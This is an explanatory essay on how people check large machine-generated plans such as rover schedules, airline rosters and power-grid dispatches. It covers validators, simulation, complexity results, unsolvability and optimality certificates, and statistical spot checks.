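# How people have verified machine-generated plans too large to inspect by hand

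## Machine-generated plans and what it means to check one

Automated planning is the use of computer programs to work out which actions to take and when. Such programs plan a Mars rover's day, an airline's monthly pilot roster and the output of each power station on a grid. A *plan* is a set of ordered or timed actions meant to reach stated goals. People tend to call it a *schedule* when it consists mostly of times and resources. The program that produces it is the *planner*, although operations researchers, who work on problems such as rosters and power grids, usually call theirs a *solver*.

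A person is still responsible for the result of a machine-generated plan, and must approve either the plan itself or, in advance, the program that will issue it. The plan may have thousands of entries, arranged in a way that no person chose. Checking it means deciding whether to approve it without redoing all of the planner's work.

### What a planner works from

A planner needs a *domain model*, a written description of the available actions, the resources they use and the rules that apply. One standard notation for domain models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) extended to cover time and quantities. Each action in PDDL has preconditions and effects. For example, before a truck can drive from one city to another, it must be in the first city, a road must lead to the second, and there must be fuel in the tank. Afterwards the truck is in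 the second city with less fuel. A separate description lists the particular trucks, their starting places and the goal, so the same domain model works for any number of problems.

A *constraint* is a rule that the plan must satisfy. Spaceflight teams call a safety constraint on operations a *flight rule*. A plan that satisfies every constraint in the domain model is *feasible*. Usually many plans are feasible, and the *objective* is the score used to choose among them, such as the least energy used or the most observations made. A feasible plan is *optimal* if no other feasible plan scores better.

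A small invented case has all of these parts. A rover's battery stands at 70% at noon, and a flight rule forbids letting it fall below 40%. The motors need half an hour of heating before a drive. Scientists want pictures from the place where the drive ends. An orbiter passes overhead from 14:00 to 14:10, which is the only chance to send data home, and the rover can do nothing else during that pass. The objective is to complete as many of the requested activities as possible, and the planner returns this:

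| Activity | Time | Battery used (points) | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preheat motors | 12:00–12:30 | 5 | 65% |
| Drive | 12:30–13:30 | 15 | 50% |
| Take images | 13:35–13:50 | 3 | 47% |
| Relay pass | 14:00–14:10 | 4 | 43% |

A *validator* is a program, separate from the planner, that checks whether a given plan is feasible. For this plan, it would do the subtraction for each row of the table, compare each total with 40 and check that no two activities overlap. The plan is feasible because the lowest figure is 43%, the drive follows the preheating, and the images come after the drive and before the relay pass.

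*Simulation* means running the plan on a model of the world, where the person running it can change the plan's assumptions. Suppose soft sand slows the wheels and the drive takes 80 minutes instead of 60. At the same rate of use, the drive uses 20 points of battery charge, and it ends at 13:50. Even if the imaging starts immediately afterward, it lasts until 14:05, five minutes into the relay pass. If the rover could do the imaging and the relay pass at once, its battery would end at 38%, below the floor. Dropping the images fixes both problems and leaves the battery at 41%. The plan's tolerance for delay isn't in the table, but it can be calculated. The battery stays at or above 40% if the drive overruns by no more than 12 minutes, and the images still fit before the pass if it overruns by no more than 15.

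Before spacecraft teams had automated planners, they built plans by hand and used software mainly to simulate them and flag breaches of flight rules, according to Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. APGEN, the planning tool at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, held each activity at a fixed time, projected the plan's effect on the rover's resources, and marked the problems. It could not help fix them, so a person had to move an activity and check again. This was slow, but whoever had placed every activity by hand had at least some idea why it was there. Automated planning became part of the daily routine with the rovers that landed in 2004, whose teams used MAPGEN, a system that kept enforcing the rules while people edited the plan.

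### How large real plans are

A reader can find the weak point in the four-line rover plan in a minute or two. Plans in daily use are too hard to check this way because they are long, their entries depend on one another, and there is little time to inspect them.

*Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (Racette, Quesnel and colleagues, 2025) uses test cases modelled on data from a major airline. The largest covers one month, with 322 pilots and 7,765 flights. The flights are grouped into 1,473 pairings, which are runs of flights that start and end at the same airport. The rules are short. A pilot may fly at most 85 hours in the month, must have at least ten days off and at least 12 hours' rest between pairings, and may work at most six days in a row. Even so, a clerk who needed five minutes to check one pilot's month would need almost 27 hours to check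 them all.

The clerk also could not safely correct one pilot's schedule without checking others. The limits on flying hours and days off apply across the whole month. Moving a pairing from one pilot to another changes both pilots' hours, rest and runs of working days. If the second pilot now exceeds 85 hours, another pairing has to move to a third pilot. Even after 27 hours of work, the clerk would not know whether a better roster exists, because there are too many possible schedules to list.

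Power grid plans involve many more interactions. A *dispatch* sets how much each generator will produce. *HIPPO* (Pan, Holzer and Chen, 2020) describes the scheduling problem at MISO, which runs the grid and the electricity market across 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. At the time, MISO had 1,390 generating units and 43,962 network buses, the points where equipment connects to the grid. By June 2026, it had about 2,000 units, according to *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026). The schedule has to keep the grid safe even if any single component fails, so a reviewer would have to check flows that the plan does not show, such as how much current each line would carry if a particular plant or transformer tripped. One set of tests in *HIPPO* covered 1,000 possible failures, 10,000 monitored branches of the network and 36 time periods, which makes 360 million combinations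 for a single schedule.

*A Configuration Based Pumped Storage Hydro Model in MISO Day-Ahead Market* (2020) reports that MISO stops its day-ahead solver after 1,200 seconds and accepts a schedule whose gap, the distance between its score and a proven limit on the best possible score, is under 1%. The operator therefore receives a schedule that is near-optimal but not guaranteed to be optimal. On the day itself, MISO recomputes the dispatch every five minutes (288 times a day), which leaves the solver well under a minute each time, according to *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Park and colleagues, 2021).

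Experienced operators may not be able to recognise a sound dispatch by its resemblance to yesterday's. In the same work, Chen and colleagues replayed MISO's procedure over the whole of 2018 on a model of the French grid, which has 1,890 generators. Across the year's 8,760 hours, they counted 5,380 different combinations of conventional plants switched on and off. On 16 days in January, the combination was different in every hour. Many of these combinations may differ by only a plant or two, so resemblance is still of some use, but an operator would often be looking at an arrangement that had never come up before.

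A Mars rover's plan is difficult to check more because of the detail behind each entry. *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes the planning tool for NASA's Perseverance rover. For an observation, the tool records which camera filters to use, the resolution, where to store the data on board and how long everything should take. Each type of activity also has formulas for its power and data use, and its own heating requirements. Engineers and scientists across North America and Europe edit the same plan at once because no single person has the expertise to judge all of it.

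The entries also constrain each other tightly. For the 2004 rovers, when an activity would not fit into the plan, the software could produce a minimal set of constraints that could not all be satisfied at once. Bresina and colleagues found that such a set could contain hundreds of constraints, and that planners on shift did not use these sets when building plans. The team had 19.5 hours to turn one day's data into the next day's commands. Only part of that time went to the plan, because the team also had to study the data, agree on the science, and write and validate the command sequences.

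### Four questions inside "is this plan right?"

Software engineers commonly divide checking into verification and validation. In *In OBP We Trust*, an account of testing Perseverance's onboard planner, Parjan and Gaines use *verification* for whether software satisfies its specification and *validation* for whether it meets its requirements and the goals behind them. For a plan, validation is too broad a category because it covers several questions that call for different evidence and often different people, so it helps to separate them.

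**Does the plan obey the written rules?** A validator can answer this by comparing the plan with the domain model. The rover plan does obey them, but the answer isn't always a plain yes or no, because some rules can be broken for a penalty. In MISO's real-time dispatch, as Chen and colleagues explain, the balance between supply and demand, the reserve requirements and the transmission limits are all *soft* constraints, which the solver may break at a high penalty in the objective. According to *Dispatch information*, from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), there are intervals in which no dispatch can satisfy every constraint, and AEMO has procedures to keep dispatch and pricing going anyway. In those intervals a control room needs to know which rules the plan breaks and by how much, and a plain "infeasible" would be of little use.

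**Are the written rules correct and complete?** Answering this means comparing the domain model with the world, and barely involves the plan. Fox and Long acknowledge that any model of a physical system simplifies it. In their own teaching example, which describes vehicles and cities, every trip lowers the fuel by one step, from full to half or from half to empty, whatever the distance. That works well for explaining a notation, but a haulier who used it would eventually have a truck run out of fuel while following a plan that was feasible under the model.

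The starting facts can also contain small errors. In the printed problem that goes with the example, the line that lets the truck go straight from Rome to Paris misspells "accessible" as "acessible". The truck has fuel for one trip, and the other route, through Berlin, takes two. Software that took the text literally would either reject the file or find that the truck cannot reach Paris.

A validator that uses the same domain model as the planner cannot catch errors of this kind, because it checks the plan against the same mistaken rules. Someone who knows the machine has to read the rules. For the small rover, that might mean asking how the 40% floor was chosen. If an engineer chose it for mild nights and it is now winter, the plan that ends at 43% satisfies the rule but endangers the rover.

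**Will the plan work when the machine carries it out?** Even if a domain model is accurate on average, a drive it estimates at 60 minutes may take 80 today. Whether the plan still works depends on how much deviation it can tolerate, and the evidence for that comes from simulation and records of past performance. The usual protection is margin, meaning extra time and energy set aside for each activity, but margin can go unused. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities under-ran by 28% on average, so the rover often had spare time and energy that nobody had planned to use.

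A rover can also break a rule without failing on Mars. The rover that ends the day at 38% has gone below its floor, but it has not run out of power. The floor exists so that a bad drive only uses up some of the safety margin. An approver who knows this will treat a predicted 38% as a reason to change the plan, and a measured 38% as a reason to look into the drive.

**Is the plan what people want?** A planner's objective includes only the preferences that someone managed to write down. Scientists working with the 2004 Mars rovers could require three pictures of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart. They had no way to record that they preferred the widest possible spacing, so a plan that spaced the pictures 30 minutes apart met the requirement. Bresina and colleagues report that MAPGEN's fully automatic mode produced plans that were near-optimal in number of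 observations but often did worse on preferences missing from the model. They thought it infeasible to encode everything the team knew about what makes a plan good.

Writing a wish down as a number does not end the matter, because someone has to choose the number. In the roster problem of Racette and colleagues, the solver maximises

total pilot satisfaction − 100 × (flights left without a regular pilot) − 1,000,000 × (promised days off that a pilot does not get).

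Satisfaction is the sum of the weights that pilots attach to the flights and short holidays they asked for. The million makes the promised days off nearly impossible to override. The 100 sets how much pilot satisfaction the airline will give up to avoid calling in an expensive reserve pilot for one flight. A crew manager who disagrees with that trade-off can object to the roster even when the solver has worked perfectly, and checking the roster against the flight-hour limits will not reveal the disagreement.

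The same complaint applies to the small rover plan, even though it satisfies every rule and completes every request. If the geologists also wanted a last picture of the rock beside the starting point, but nobody entered the request, the rover will drive away at 12:30 without taking it.

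## Why checking a plan is easier than making one, and where it is not

A computer can usually check whether a plan follows the written rules much faster than it can find one. This advantage shrinks or disappears when someone wants proof that no plan exists, or that no better one does. Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, explains both facts.

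### Finding a plan and following one

Many of the results concern STRIPS, a simple form of planning that PDDL grew out of. A STRIPS problem consists of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, goals, and actions with preconditions and effects. A problem with *n* facts has 2ⁿ possible states, so 30 facts allow more than a billion.

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Most theorists believe that no fast method solves them all, but nobody has proved it. Simpler actions help little, because the result holds even if every action has at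 most two preconditions and two effects.

Bylander's argument that memory suffices also shows why the search can take so long. To find out whether a plan of up to 1,024 steps exists, the computer picks a state for the midpoint, then checks whether up to 512 steps can lead from the start to that state and up to another 512 from there to the goal. It halves each part again until only single steps remain. Ten halvings are enough, so it holds only about ten midpoints in memory at once, but it may have to try every possible state at every midpoint.

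A finished plan removes all these choices. To check the rover plan, a validator keeps a record of the current state, which at noon is a 70% battery, cold motors and a rover at its starting place. It then goes down the table:

1. **Preheat, 12:00.** Nothing else is running. The battery falls from 70% to 65%, which is above 40%. The motors are now warm.
2. **Drive, 12:30.** The preheating has ended and the motors are warm. The battery falls to 50%. The rover is now at its destination.
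3. **Images, 13:35.** The drive ended at 13:30 and the rover is in the right place. The battery falls to 47%.
4. **Relay pass, 14:00.** The images ended at 13:50 and the orbiter is overhead. The battery falls to 43%.

Finally, the validator compares its record with the list of requests. Each row takes a few lookups, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. A program searching for the plan has 24 possible orders to consider for four activities and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Good planners rule out most of these without trying them, but nobody knows how to prevent search time from growing this rapidly in the worst case.

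The organisers of the 2002 planning competition had about 5,000 plans to judge, and Fox and Long describe validating them in essentially this way. *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes a checker that Feather and Smith built in 1999 for the planner of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which also relied on checking a plan being easier than making one. They could use a general-purpose database because it only had to answer queries about one finished plan. The checker tested a typical plan against more than 200 timing constraints in about two minutes.

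Feather and Smith linked their checker to Manuel Blum's notion of a "simple checker". *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) defines this notion precisely. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function *f* and has just given an answer for input *x*. If P is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. If the answer for *x* is wrong, the checker must reject it with the same probability. The checker may run P on other inputs, but its own work must take less time than computing *f* from scratch.

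To check a sorted list of a million names, for example, a program confirms that each adjacent pair is in alphabetical order and that the names are the same as in the original list. The check works however the list was sorted. It guarantees only that this list is correct, and the sorting program may still fail on another. Someone approving a roster tonight needs a guarantee only for that roster, and can get it without trusting the solver's several hundred thousand lines of code.

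### When the times are still open

Some plans give limits on times instead of exact times, so that whoever carries them out can absorb delays. Checking such a plan means finding out whether at least one set of clock times satisfies all the limits.

Take the rover again, with soft sand that stretches the drive to 80 minutes. Let N be noon, S the start of the drive and E its end, all in minutes. Preheating means that S is at least 30 minutes after N. The drive puts E at least 80 minutes after S. The images take 15 minutes and must end by 14:00, so E is at most 105 minutes after N. Each limit can take the same form, an upper limit on a difference:

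- N − S ≤ −30
- S − E ≤ −80
- E − N ≤ 105

Adding the three lines cancels every letter on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −5, which is impossible. In a drawing of the network, each event is a point, and each limit "v − u ≤ w" is an arrow from u to v labeled w. The contradiction is a loop, N to E to S to N, whose numbers add up to less than zero. The limits are consistent exactly when the network has no such *negative cycle*.

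The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds negative cycles without listing every round trip. It gives every event the value 0. Then it goes through the arrows repeatedly, and whenever the value at an arrow's head exceeds the value at its tail plus the arrow's number, it lowers the head to that sum. Here it takes the arrows in the order E to S, S to N, N to E:

| | 60-minute drive: N, S, E | 80-minute drive: N, S, E |
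|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Round 1 | −90, −60, 0 | −110, −80, −5 |
| Round 2 | −90, −60, 0 | −115, −85, −10 |
| Round 3 | −90, −60, 0 | −120, −90, −15 |

With the 60-minute drive, the values settle into a timetable in which S is 30 minutes after N and E is 90 minutes after N, so the drive runs from 12:30 to 13:30. With the 80-minute drive, the values keep falling by five. If a timetable exists for three events, the values settle within two rounds, so a change in the third round proves that none exists. The number of comparisons is at most the number of events times the number of limits, or five million for a plan with 1,000 events and 5,000 limits.

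The method is fast because each limit concerns one pair of events in a known order. The rule that the rover does one thing at a time allows either order, with the drive before the images or after them. If the plan fixes the order, the rule becomes an ordinary limit. But a plan that leaves 20 such pairs undecided produces 2²⁰ possible networks, more than a million, and the checker then has to do part of the planner's search.

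Plans are also harder to check when they include durations that nobody controls. If the drive may take anything from 60 to 80 minutes, the network is consistent, because a 60-minute drive satisfies every limit. But no one can choose how long the drive takes, so the checker has to test whether the plan works for every possible duration, and this one fails at 80 minutes. Plans that branch on what the machine observes can also have many cases to check. With ten yes-or-no observations, a plan may have 1,024 possible courses, each easy to check by itself.

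### Proving that there is no plan, or no cheaper one

Sometimes the planner reports that no plan can meet all the goals, and the team has to drop a request. With no plan to step through, the team could trust the planner or ask for a *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple program confirm the answer without repeating the search.

*Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) describes a way to certify that a planning problem has no solution. The certificate is based on a set of states that includes the starting state, includes no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. If such a set exists, no sequence of actions can reach the goal.

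Fox and Long's truck gives a very small example. Its road from Rome to Paris is misspelled, and it has half a tank of fuel, enough for one trip. The set needs only two situations, "in Rome with half a tank", which is the start, and "in Berlin with an empty tank". Neither is in Paris. The only road from Rome that the software recognises leads to Berlin, and from there the truck cannot move. A reader can confirm this in seconds, but real sets may have billions of members, so the certificate describes them with a logical formula in a form that a verifier can test quickly.

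Eriksson and colleagues modified an existing planner to write certificates and tested it on 702 unsolvable problems, using two methods of estimating the distance to the goal. With the first method, the ordinary planner proved 212 problems unsolvable, the certificate-writing version proved 136, and the verifier confirmed 123 of those. With the second, the counts were 223, 191 and 155. The verifier therefore confirmed 58% and 70% as many results as the ordinary planner produced, even though it had four hours per problem and the planner had only 30 minutes. The implementation was a first prototype and had not been optimised.

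Certificates that a planning problem is unsolvable, or that a plan is optimal, can be exponentially long in the worst case unless NP = PSPACE, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. Better engineering cannot remove this limit. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If every unsolvable planning problem had a short certificate, the hardest problems in PSPACE would belong to NP, which few theorists expect.

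Similarly, to show that a plan of cost 10 is optimal, the planner has to prove that the problem has no solution of lower cost. That can be hard even where finding a plan is easy. In the blocks world, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, Bylander notes that one can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard.

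Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend closed sets to account for cost. Each element of their set pairs a state with the cost so far. The set includes the initial state at cost zero, no action that keeps the total cost below the claimed optimum leads out of it, and it contains no goal state with a cost below that optimum. They argue mathematically that writing the certificate slows a standard search algorithm by at most a constant factor, but they give no measurements. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that a valid certificate of this kind guarantees the lower bound on plan cost. AI models did much of the formalisation.

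### Proving that no schedule scores higher

For one large class of problems, optimality certificates are short and easy to check. In a *linear program*, the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums, and the variables may take fractional values. Suppose two power plants share a line that can carry 4 units, and the first plant can produce at most 2. A unit from the first plant earns 3 and a unit from the second earns 2. The task is to maximise 3x + 2y, subject to

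x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The solver returns x = 2 and y = 2, which scores 10. To show that nothing scores higher, take the first constraint twice and add the second:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 2, which is 3x + 2y ≤ 10.

The certificate is the two multipliers, 2 and 1. Duality theory guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every linear program with an optimal solution, so the certificate never needs more than one number per constraint. The multipliers also bound how far a schedule falls short of the optimum. If the solver had stopped at x = 2 and y = 1.9, with a score of 9.8, the multipliers would prove that no schedule could score more than 0.2 higher. The gap that MISO accepts in its day-ahead schedule is a bound of this kind.

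Most schedules also contain whole-number choices, such as whether a plant is on or off, or whether a pilot flies a pairing. Suppose the line can carry only 3.5 units and both outputs must be whole numbers. The same multipliers now give a limit of 9, but the best schedule, x = 2 and y = 1, scores 8. Rounding closes the gap, because two whole numbers that add up to at most 3.5 must add up to at most 3. Twice the rounded constraint plus the second constraint gives 3x + 2y ≤ 8.

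Often the solver must also split the problem into cases. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, ask for whole numbers x and y that satisfy

2x + 3y ≥ 1, 3x − 4y ≤ 2, −x + 6y ≤ 3.

Fractions work, for example x = 10/17 and y = −1/17. Whole numbers do not, as three cases show:

- If x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, then 2x + 3y is at most 0, which breaks the first constraint.
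- If x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1, then −x + 6y is at least 6, which breaks the third.
- If x ≥ 1, the second constraint makes y at least ¼, and so at least 1. But three times the third constraint plus the second gives 14y ≤ 11, so y is less than 1.

Their certificate format, VIPR, records this reasoning as a *proof log*, a list of lines that a program can check from top to bottom. A line may introduce a case as an assumption, add up earlier lines with stated multipliers, round a number, or merge two cases that have reached the same conclusion. The example takes eleven lines. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that each answer is certified separately because the solver's code is too large and complicated for anyone to prove it correct.

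### What the proofs cost

When variables must be whole numbers, each split can double the number of cases, and a short certificate may not exist. Checking times vary widely in practice. Cheung and colleagues tested VIPR on 107 problems. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) used VIPR to prove one case of a mathematical conjecture, in 38 parts. For problems with only yes-or-no variables, *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) and *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) used another checker, VeriPB. The last column below compares the checking time with the solver's running time while keeping a log.

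| Work | What it solved | Extra solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | 39 easier problems (averages) | 107% | 0.24 times solving |
| *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* | One conjecture, case n = 8 | 123% | 0.05 times solving |
| *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* | 741 problems (medians) | 10.7% | 5.9 times solving |
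| *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* | About 700 problems (medians) | 19% | 43 times solving |

With VeriPB, checking an answer took longer than finding it, probably partly because its logs can skip steps the checker can fill in, which shortens the logs but gives the checker more work. A VIPR log includes every multiplier, so checking is mostly arithmetic. VIPR's checking also looks faster by comparison because the solver behind those two rows works with exact fractions and is already slow. Some of the slowdown that Cheung and colleagues measured came from restricting the solver to methods it could log, and writing the files took only about 7% of the time.

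Keeping a log now takes fairly little extra time. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) reports average slowdowns of 14% to 29%. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the current version of SCIP can write VIPR logs, and the overhead of logging and checking does not exceed the solving time. But in the MaxSAT tests, a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long with logging. The team that ran those tests considers checking the logs too slow for practical use. If checking took 43 times as long as solving, a 20-minute run such as MISO's day-ahead calculation would need more than 14 hours of checking.

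Logs can also be too large to check. For the conjecture, earlier researchers had estimated that the log of a single run would exceed a terabyte, more than the checker could process. Splitting the problem into 38 parts reduced the total to 14 gigabytes, but the team then had to confirm separately that the parts covered every case. Much of a log may be unnecessary. Cheung and colleagues wrote a program that deletes lines the conclusion does not depend on, which cut one log from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes. They could also check the bounds in logs from runs that had stopped early, which would suit an operator who accepts a small gap.

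### Where an easy check stops being easy

Following a plan takes time in proportion to its length, and a problem that is short to describe can have a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one, needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, or over a billion for 30 discs. Rover plans and rosters stay manageable partly because they cover a fixed period, such as a day for a rover or a month for a roster.

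Researchers do not fully understand when plans must be long. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which every action has one precondition and one effect. They found a six-fact problem whose shortest plan has 39 actions, which a person could check by hand. Proving that no six-fact problem needs a longer plan took about two weeks on one processor core. They also found a seven-fact problem whose shortest plan has 50 actions, but could not prove that no other seven-fact problem needs a longer one.

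Plans are harder to check when quantities change continuously. The rover table gives the battery level only at the end of each activity. If the solar panels recharge the battery late in a long drive, the level could dip below 40% halfway and recover before the next entry. To catch this, a validator has to check the level throughout the drive. Fox and Long found that this is manageable when quantities follow simple linear or quadratic formulas and do not affect one another, but there may be no general method for solving more complicated equations.

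The validator also has to accept small deviations because of rounding. If a plan needs an action at time √2, the time can only be written as a rounded decimal such as 1.41. An operator with an imperfect clock would want a stricter test, which would require the plan to work at every timing close to the printed one as well, but that test is intractable.

A certificate, like a validator, cannot reveal a mistake in the formal description of the problem. The truck's certificate is valid even though the description contains a misspelling. *RPX* (2026) certifies that one numerical model is a valid reformulation of another, but leaves the translation from ordinary language into the first model to a separate check. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) relies in its own proof on a symmetry argument that it asserts but does not log, so the checker never tested it. Wang and Abdulaziz translated planning problems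 into a form that an existing checker could handle. An error in the translation could have produced a valid certificate for the wrong problem, so they proved the translation correct in Isabelle.

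## What a spot check can show

People still have to judge what a validator cannot, such as whether a rule is out of date, but they can read only part of a large plan. In a *spot check*, a reviewer inspects a sample and infers the quality of the rest. How much they can infer depends heavily on whether errors are visible in a single row.

### Sampling in factories

Engineers in the Bell telephone system worked out the basic method, which became known as *acceptance sampling*, in the 1920s. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) wanted to protect buyers from bad batches of goods with as little inspection as possible. Use of the method grew greatly during the Second World War, and the wartime sampling plans evolved into a US military standard, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982).

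An inspector draws a random sample from a batch and counts the defective pieces. If the count is within a set limit, the batch passes. Otherwise the inspector examines every remaining piece and replaces the bad ones. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) give the example of a batch of 1,000 pieces in which the buyer will tolerate 3% defective. The buyer accepts a 10% risk of passing a batch that bad. An inspector can meet this standard by examining 75 pieces and allowing no defects, or by examining 170 and allowing two.

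If the factory's usual defect rate is only 0.45%, the sample of 75 leads to more inspection overall than the sample of 170. Under its stricter limit, 29% of batches will fail and need full inspection, compared with 4% under the looser limit for the sample of 170. Counting those full inspections, the inspector examines an average of 340 pieces per batch with the sample of 75 and 205 with the sample of 170.

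This procedure does not fully suit plans. It deliberately lets some defects through, and Dodge and Romig warn that sampling may not suit features of vital importance if inspecting every piece is feasible. A pilot's minimum rest is such a feature, and a validator can check every instance of it. The procedure also requires full inspection when a sample fails, which no person can do for a plan too large to read. A reviewer who finds too many errors can reject the plan and run the planner again, but the new plan may have different errors in different rows.

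### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer checks *n* random rows and finds nothing wrong. If a fraction *p* of all rows are wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* observations with no errors, the 95% upper bound *p* on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*.

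In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. He applied it to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

Suppose 20 of a plan's 10,000 assignments are wrong. Each wrong assignment has a 99% chance of being left out of a random sample of 100, so the sample misses all 20 with a probability of about 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A reviewer who finds no errors in the sample can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 300 assignments are wrong.

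To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors, the reviewer needs to read about 1,400 of the 10,000 rows, which takes 23 hours at a minute per row. The rule of three gives 1,500, but the true figure is a little lower because the reviewer never draws the same row twice. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, the reviewer would have to read 9,975 rows.

Treating the upper bound as a best guess can lead to mistakes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, that caused no serious reactions in 167 people. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its risk at 1.8%, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They calculate that someone who expected the new agent to be roughly similar could be 95% sure, after those 167 patients,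 that its risk was below 0.11%. A reviewer can use a planner's past record in the same way, as long as the software and the rules have not changed much since.

The upper bound is not always the cautious choice, either. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder on a test that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they used the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, and a 5.3% chance when they used their best estimate of that rate. Similarly, if a monitor has never raised a false alarm, a controller could take its first warning too lightly by using the upper bound as the monitor's false-alarm rate.

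### Errors that lie between rows

Many of a plan's errors don't show in any one row. A roster might give a pilot two flights that are both fine on their own but leave only eight hours' rest between them. The chance that a random 100 rows out of 10,000 include both flights is

(100 / 10,000) × (99 / 9,999) ≈ 1 / 10,000.

Even if the roster has 20 such conflicts, all between different rows, the sample has only about a 1 in 500 chance of including both rows of any conflict. For a 95% chance of including at least one complete conflict, the reviewer would need to sample about 3,700 rows, compared with 1,400 for errors visible in a single row. Software testers have a similar problem with faults that appear only when two particular settings are combined, and some choose their test cases so that every pair of settings occurs together.

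A spot check can catch far more if the reviewer also checks the entries related to each sampled row. If they open the pilot's calendar for each of the 100 flights, they can spot the short rest when either flight is in the sample, which happens about 2% of the time. That is 200 times as often as when they check the sampled rows alone, although each row takes longer to check.

### Choosing what to read

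The reviewer can also pick people, machines or days at random and read every assignment for each one. Suppose the 10,000 assignments are split evenly among 100 workers. Reading all 100 assignments for one random worker gives a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a particular double booking, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for 100 rows chosen at random from the whole plan.

Reading one pilot's month and reading one whole day of the schedule reveal different errors, so a reviewer who wants to catch both kinds has to sample both ways. A pilot's month shows short rests and excess hours. A whole day shows a flight with two captains or none, but it doesn't show monthly hours and may not show a short rest that runs past midnight.

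Reading a plan in blocks, such as whole days, works badly when errors cluster. If all 20 wrong rows fall on one public holiday, a reviewer who reads three random days out of 30 has a 90% chance of missing them all. Reading 1,000 rows picked at random from the whole plan is about the same amount of work, and lowers that chance to 12%.

A clean sample also proves less when errors cluster. In the airline roster of Racette and colleagues, 30 of the 322 pilots have about 720 flights between them. If one bad setting tends to spoil a pilot's whole month, a reviewer who finds no errors in those flights effectively has 30 observations, and by the rule of three, up to 10% of the pilots could have a bad month. Applying the rule to all 720 flights would give an upper bound of 0.4%, but that assumes errors occur independently from flight to flight.

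Sampling by risk means reading more of the rows where errors seem likely. Some power markets do something similar when software flags unusual results for a person to examine. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong rows are among 500 assignments that changed at the last minute. A reviewer who draws all 100 rows from those 500 has a 97% chance of finding an error, up from 18% when sampling at random from all the rows. If all the errors are elsewhere, the chance is zero. Drawing 50 rows from the late changes and 50 from the rest gives an 80% chance in the first case and 10% in the second. I would usually split the sample this way, since a sample drawn only from the suspect rows can't reveal errors in the other 9,500.

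Checking totals covers every row of the plan. If 10,000 assignments should fill 10,000 shifts and one shift appears twice, another must be empty, and counting the distinct shifts will reveal the gap. But errors can cancel out. If one pilot's hours are two too high and another's are two too low, the fleet's total is still right, and only the totals for each pilot show the mistake.

### Where errors fall, and who can predict the sample

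When single rows are sampled at random, the chance of finding an error doesn't depend on how the errors are spread. A sample of 100 misses all 20 wrong rows 82% of the time, whether they are scattered or all on one day. But every row must have the same chance of selection, whatever it contains, and the reviewer must recognise an error on seeing it. Dodge and Romig assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect. If a reviewer notices only half the errors they see, the chance that the sample of 1,400 exposes at least one falls from 95% to 77%.

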